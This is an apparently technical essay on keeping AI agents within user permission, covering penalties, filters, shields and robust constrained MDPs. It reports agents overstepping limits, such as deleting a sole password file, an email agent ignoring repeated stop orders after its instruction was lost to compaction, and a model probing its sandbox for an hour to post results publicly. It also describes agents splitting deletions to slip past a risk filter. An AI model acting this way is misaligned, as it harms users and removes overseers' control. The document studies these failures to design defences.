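A filter that checks for permission has to decide when an unclear reply counts as a grant, so it needs a threshold $t$ even though it has no penalty. Rearranging the formula above gives the penalty that would lead to the same threshold:

$$L = b + \frac{c}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a penalty of 110 for a batch worth 10. The designer can therefore set the threshold by judging how bad a mistaken deletion would be, which seems less arbitrary than picking a probability directly.

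The filter has an advantage over the penalty here because its threshold stays at 0.99 whatever the batch is worth to the agent. Under a penalty, the more reward the agent expects, the weaker the evidence of permission it needs. If the penalty is 110, for example, an agent that values a batch at 100 deletes it when $p$ exceeds 0.9.

A permission filter can run into the same problem as the skiers case. Suppose the filter tolerates a 1% risk per tool call, and each of forty messages has an independent 0.5% chance of being a receipt that the user's permission doesn't cover. A single call that deletes all forty has an 18% chance of including a receipt, so the filter blocks it. But it allows forty separate calls, because each carries only a 0.5% risk. An agent trained with this filter could learn to split its deletions. The designer should therefore apply the threshold to the combined risk of all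 the calls in a fixed unit, such as the user's request. Splitting makes no difference if the only doubt is whether the agent has understood the user's reply, because each separate call then carries the same risk as the single call.

Adding up risk over the agent's entire deployment would bring back Huemer's objection. If each deletion has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake passes 10% after 106 deletions, and the filter would then have to block even clearly approved deletions. A running total is more useful as a reason to audit the log.

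### How often agents overstep an unclear scope

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Many of its 286 tasks involve unclear permission: an instruction with no stated limit, a phrase with two plausible meanings, or an old instruction that no longer applies. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and framework.

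More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures such as vague instructions led to more overstepping (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%), so protecting agents against attackers would still leave much of the overstepping in place.

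Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may ask more often on tasks where the limit is easier to notice. The user was also a language model with fixed wishes that refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed, whereas a real user might be tired, unsure or easy to persuade. In 68.4% of the overstepping runs that contained a question, the agent didn't ask until after it had overstepped.

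Reviewers can also disagree about what the user authorized. In one task, the user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent added the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer counted the extra details as unauthorized, but the AI judge accepted them as context.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested what happens when the prompt states the limits explicitly. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing some obvious rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four coding agents they tried deleted that file.

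They first ran Claude Code with three models on 76 scenarios, with and without a paragraph that spelled out what the user had agreed to. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The full set of 500 scenarios also varied the style of the prompt, the files and the distractions. There, the rates with the least and most explicit limits differed by only 2.6 percentage points for Claude Code with GLM-4.6, which could easily be chance. Explicit limits probably help, but generally less than the first result suggests.

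The choice of agent product mattered more. These are the rates of overstepping in the full set, which covered about 7,500 runs including those with other models:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

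Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to the fact that it asks before continuing. OpenHands completed at least as many tasks as the others, so asking first did not obviously make it less useful. But the products also differ in their prompts and tools, and the experiment didn't test the effect of asking separately. The rates may also be somewhat too high. When people rechecked 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 that the automatic judge had flagged and found none that it had missed.

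### Do soft rules fail more gently?

One argument for penalties is that they limit the damage from a mistaken rule, because the agent can still break the rule when the reward is large enough. Suppose a malicious message will send itself to all the user's contacts within the hour. The user is asleep, and the rule requiring permission for deletions has no exception for emergencies. If the task reward for stopping the message is 50 and the penalty for deleting without permission is 20, the agent deletes it for a net reward of 30. A shield, which blocks any action the rule forbids, would prevent the deletion, and the message would spread. If two rules conflict, a shield can also leave the agent with no permitted action.

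But the same penalty also fails to stop the agent from deleting an ordinary batch worth 50 when the user has refused permission, a case where the rule was right.

Penalties can also fail abruptly. If the designer sets the penalty at 9.9 instead of 10.1, an error of 2%, the fully trained email agent goes from obeying every refusal to overriding all of them. Errors in a budget have a more gradual effect, because doubling the budget only doubles the number of breaches.

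A mistaken hard block, by contrast, can do little harm if the agent has another option. Anthropic says that after a block in Claude Code, for instance, the agent can ask the user for approval. If the email agent's filter works the same way, wrongly listing a harmless action leads to one extra question. With the malicious message, the agent could try to wake the user, or it could quarantine the message if that action isn't also on the list.

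## Does the rule hold in situations the agent was not trained on?

Most systems stop computing the agent's reward after deployment, so a penalty or breach budget then affects behavior only through the habits the agent learned in training. A filter still acts while the agent is in use, but its detector and its model of the environment can be out of date. Both kinds of rule can therefore fail under distribution shift, when the situations the agent meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on.

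Suppose the email agent learned to ask permission and obey the answer when the penalty was 20 and each batch was worth 10. It then encounters a batch worth 100, such as a folder of huge attachments in a nearly full mailbox.

If the agent replans with the same reward and penalty, it now overrides refusals. Asking and then deleting regardless of the answer is worth $99 - 0.4 \times 20 = 91$, compared with $-1 + 0.6 \times 100 = 59$ for asking and obeying.

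An agent that acts on a learned policy doesn't redo this calculation. It may keep asking and obeying, even though a penalty of 20 would have been too small to teach that habit if batches had been worth 100 during training. Or it may lose the habit, for instance because it learned to ask about newsletters and the new batches are attachments. The designer can't predict which will happen from the size of the penalty.

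A filter blocks the deletion no matter how much the batch is worth, but only if its detector reads the user's answer correctly. Suppose the detector mistakes 5% of refusals for permission among the users in the test, but 30% among new users who write in another language. If 40% of users refuse, unwanted deletions rise from 2% of runs to 12%.

### Learning the wrong habit

An agent can stay competent in a new situation but pursue a goal its designer didn't intend, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a video game in which the agent had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so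 the agent could not learn from the reward which goal was intended. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example closer to asking permission. The researchers showed a language model sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum. When a sum had no unknown variables, the model still asked a needless question.

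An email agent could learn the wrong rule if every simulated user in its training refused with the word "no". "Stop when the user refuses" and "stop when the reply contains 'no'" would then lead to the same actions in training. In use, the agent might ask somebody whether to delete their messages, get the reply "leave them", and delete them anyway. More varied refusals in training would help, but a larger penalty would not, because both rules would still earn the same reward.

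### The inbox that was too large

Summer Yue gave her OpenClaw agent its rule as an instruction in a conversation. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a program replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. By Yue's account, the agent lost her instruction when this happened.

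Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing and told it three times to stop, but it kept issuing commands to clear old mail. She then killed the processes on her computer, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Afterward, the agent wrote into its memory that it must get approval first.

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Yue had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one. The AI Incident Database also worded its title for *Incident 1542* more cautiously than most headlines, writing that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails.

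If Yue is right, more testing on the small inbox would not have revealed the problem, because that inbox was presumably never large enough to trigger compaction.

A filter outside the model would have kept its own record of permission, and compaction would not have changed that record. Yue never approved anything, so the permission automaton would have stayed in Absent and the filter would have blocked every deletion it recognized. The filter could also have treated her first "stop" as an order to block all other actions.

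The filter would have needed to recognize deletions inside typed commands and scripts, since that was how the agent worked. To enforce Yue's whole instruction, it would also have needed to cover archiving. The agent would still have lost the instruction, so it might have kept trying to delete messages. If each attempt had produced an approval prompt, Yue would have faced a long series of them, and people start approving dangerous commands when they see many prompts in a row.

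### How often summaries lose the rule

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the case with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user told it to suggest deletions but not make them. After compaction, the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted emails without approval afterward. A designer who had seen only the part of each session before compaction could have been 95% confident that the agent would delete emails without approval in fewer than 3% of sessions.

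In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had dropped the instruction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) and *The Missing Boundary* (2026) also compared summaries that kept a rule with summaries that dropped it. *Governance Decay* tested seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders.

| Study | Violations if the summary kept the rule | Violations if it lost the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8% (2 of 25 sessions) | 37% (28 of 75) |
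| Chen | 0% | 38% |
| *The Missing Boundary* | 0% | 87% |

The tasks differ too much to compare the rows, but in each study the agents broke the rule far more often when the summary left it out.

Summaries easily lose such rules because they are meant to keep the task going. The summarizing methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept an average of only 17% of users' standing instructions across three kinds of conversation. The methods kept more in shorter conversations, including about 90% in one set when the conversations were a tenth of the usual length. Marking an instruction as important also helped, but the best combination of method and wording on that set kept only 38% at full length.

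Whether an agent follows its rules can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. In Chen's tests, an agent running on the model GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when GLM had also written the summary, but in 53% when DeepSeek had written it. A developer who switches to a cheaper summarizer could therefore cause the agent to break a permission rule without changing the agent itself.

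Chen also found that models can keep following habits from training after compaction removes the written rule. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. The increase was only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. "Ask before deleting newsletters" is probably closer to a company-specific rule, since many users would happily let an agent delete them.

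The simplest remedy is to store the rule separately from the summary. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which many programs leave intact during compaction. Adding the rule back after each compaction also brought violations to zero. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy the user's standing instructions into a separate list, which the program attached to every summary. The list kept over 90% of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%.

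But the model can still disobey a rule that is in its context. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction. This may be partly because some summaries had already described the task as deleting emails. A separate list works better as input to a filter than as another reminder to the model.

Developers can also train models to remember instructions better. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training to improve this produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. It gave no figures and did not say how much of the forgetting came from compaction.

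The same report describes a sandbox that failed because the agent had changed. OpenAI told its long-running model to post its results on a benchmark only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to post them publicly on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one. Earlier models had given up, so tests with them would have made the sandbox look secure. Designers should therefore retest a hard constraint whenever they change the model it restricts.

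### Budgets in a changed environment

A constrained MDP limits breaches only in the training environment. Users there refused 40% of the email agent's requests, so with a budget of 0.1 breaches per run, the agent learned to override a quarter of refusals. If new users refuse 80%, the same policy results in $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$ breaches per run, twice the budget. During training, the multiplier would have risen in response, but it is usually fixed after deployment.

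As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give a bound on how far the cost can exceed what training in simulation suggested. In simplified form,

$$J_C^{\text{real}} \le J_C^{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L\, D,$$

where $D$ is the average mismatch between the simulated and real next states, and $L$ is how sharply the expected future cost can change between similar states. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. In long tasks, even a small mismatch could therefore use up the whole safety margin.

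One response is to require the limit to hold in a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible environments. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, study this problem, the robust constrained MDP. In the notation used for budgets above, it is

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_R(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi, P) \le d.$$

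Suppose the designer expects between 20% and 80% of users to refuse. To stay within 0.1 breaches in the worst case, when 80% refuse, the agent can override only one refusal in eight. If 40% refuse, the agent commits 0.05 breaches, and the protection lowers its reward from 6 to 5.5. If 90% refuse, which the designer did not allow for, the agent exceeds the budget again.

These problems are harder to solve because the worst environment for the reward may not be the worst for the cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that strong duality can fail in this setting, and the usual multiplier methods rely on it. The paper's method uses no multiplier. If the policy violates a requirement, the method reduces that violation, and otherwise it raises the reward.

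In one test, an agent could reach its target by a short path near dangerous squares or by a longer, safer one. After ordinary constrained training on a floor with perfect grip, the agent took the short path, where it could break its safety limit if the floor became slippery. An agent trained with the robust method took the longer path. In another test, a car had to climb a hill without going too fast. When gravity was 20% stronger than normal, the car trained with the robust method broke the speed limit much less than the one with ordinary training.

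A robust method can still fail to find a policy within the limit. Ganguly and colleagues tested their own method and an earlier robust method on a problem with a swimmer in a dangerous river. Their method found a policy within the limit, but the earlier one did not.

A simpler approach by As and colleagues works with standard training programs. They run several versions of the simulator and add to the cost wherever the versions disagree about what happens next, so the agent learns to avoid situations that the simulator may have wrong. On two real robots, this kept the agent within its limits without any training outside the simulator. The email agent's designer could do the same with several kinds of simulated user, though this would help only if real users resembled at least some of them.

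### Checking the rule at run time

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) compared limits applied during training with a shield applied at run time, using simulated diabetes patients. The agents recommended insulin and meals, and were trained with eight safe-learning algorithms across three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups. Agents that had met their limits in training often broke them with new patients. A shield that predicted each patient's blood sugar and discouraged risky recommendations increased the time spent in the healthy range by 13% to 14% for the stronger algorithms.

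This shield is weaker than one with a formal proof because it makes risky actions less likely but doesn't rule them all out. Its designers switched off the predictions when blood sugar was already somewhat low, because small errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections. A fixed rule blocks all insulin only below a lower emergency threshold.

An adaptive shield updates its predictions as conditions change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) tests one on simulated robots whose weight, friction and other properties vary. The shield estimates these properties from the robot's recent movements, predicts the result of each possible action, and keeps a larger safety margin when its recent predictions have been inaccurate.

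The properties ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 during training. The test used values outside that range, as low as 0.15 or as high as 2.5, and more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that discouraged risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six existing methods, even though those methods were given the true properties. It intervened on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and made runs about 5% to 45% slower.

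Its guarantee limits the long-run rate of violations to

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is how often the real outcome falls outside the predicted margin, and $\bar\epsilon$ allows for steps where the shield finds no safe action. With the 2% target for $\delta$ used in the tests and an $\bar\epsilon$ of 5%, the limit is 6.9%. That may be acceptable for a robot brushing against an obstacle, but it is a poor guarantee for deletions without permission. The paper itself warns of false confidence if people rely on the shield in conditions that its data did not cover.

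The email agent's simplest filter makes no predictions, so changes in the environment matter mainly when they create a new way to delete messages. This would happen, for example, if the filter lets the agent move messages to the trash freely and the mail provider later starts emptying it.

Some shields can detect such a change and repair themselves. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield whose assumptions about the environment are written as logical formulas. When an event contradicts them, the system revises the formulas and computes a new shield. For the email agent, it could add "messages in the trash may disappear" to the assumptions and start requiring permission to move messages there, but only after the first messages had disappeared.

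A repair can also weaken the specification too much. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) points out that a system can trivially fit any new event by dropping all its assumptions and guarantees, and therefore looks for repairs that keep as much of the original specification as possible. The 2025 method may also change the guarantees when correcting the assumptions isn't enough, which for a permission rule could mean allowing a deletion the user never approved. The designer can let the system tighten the filter automatically but should require the user's approval before it loosens anything, as Progent does when a model proposes wider permissions.
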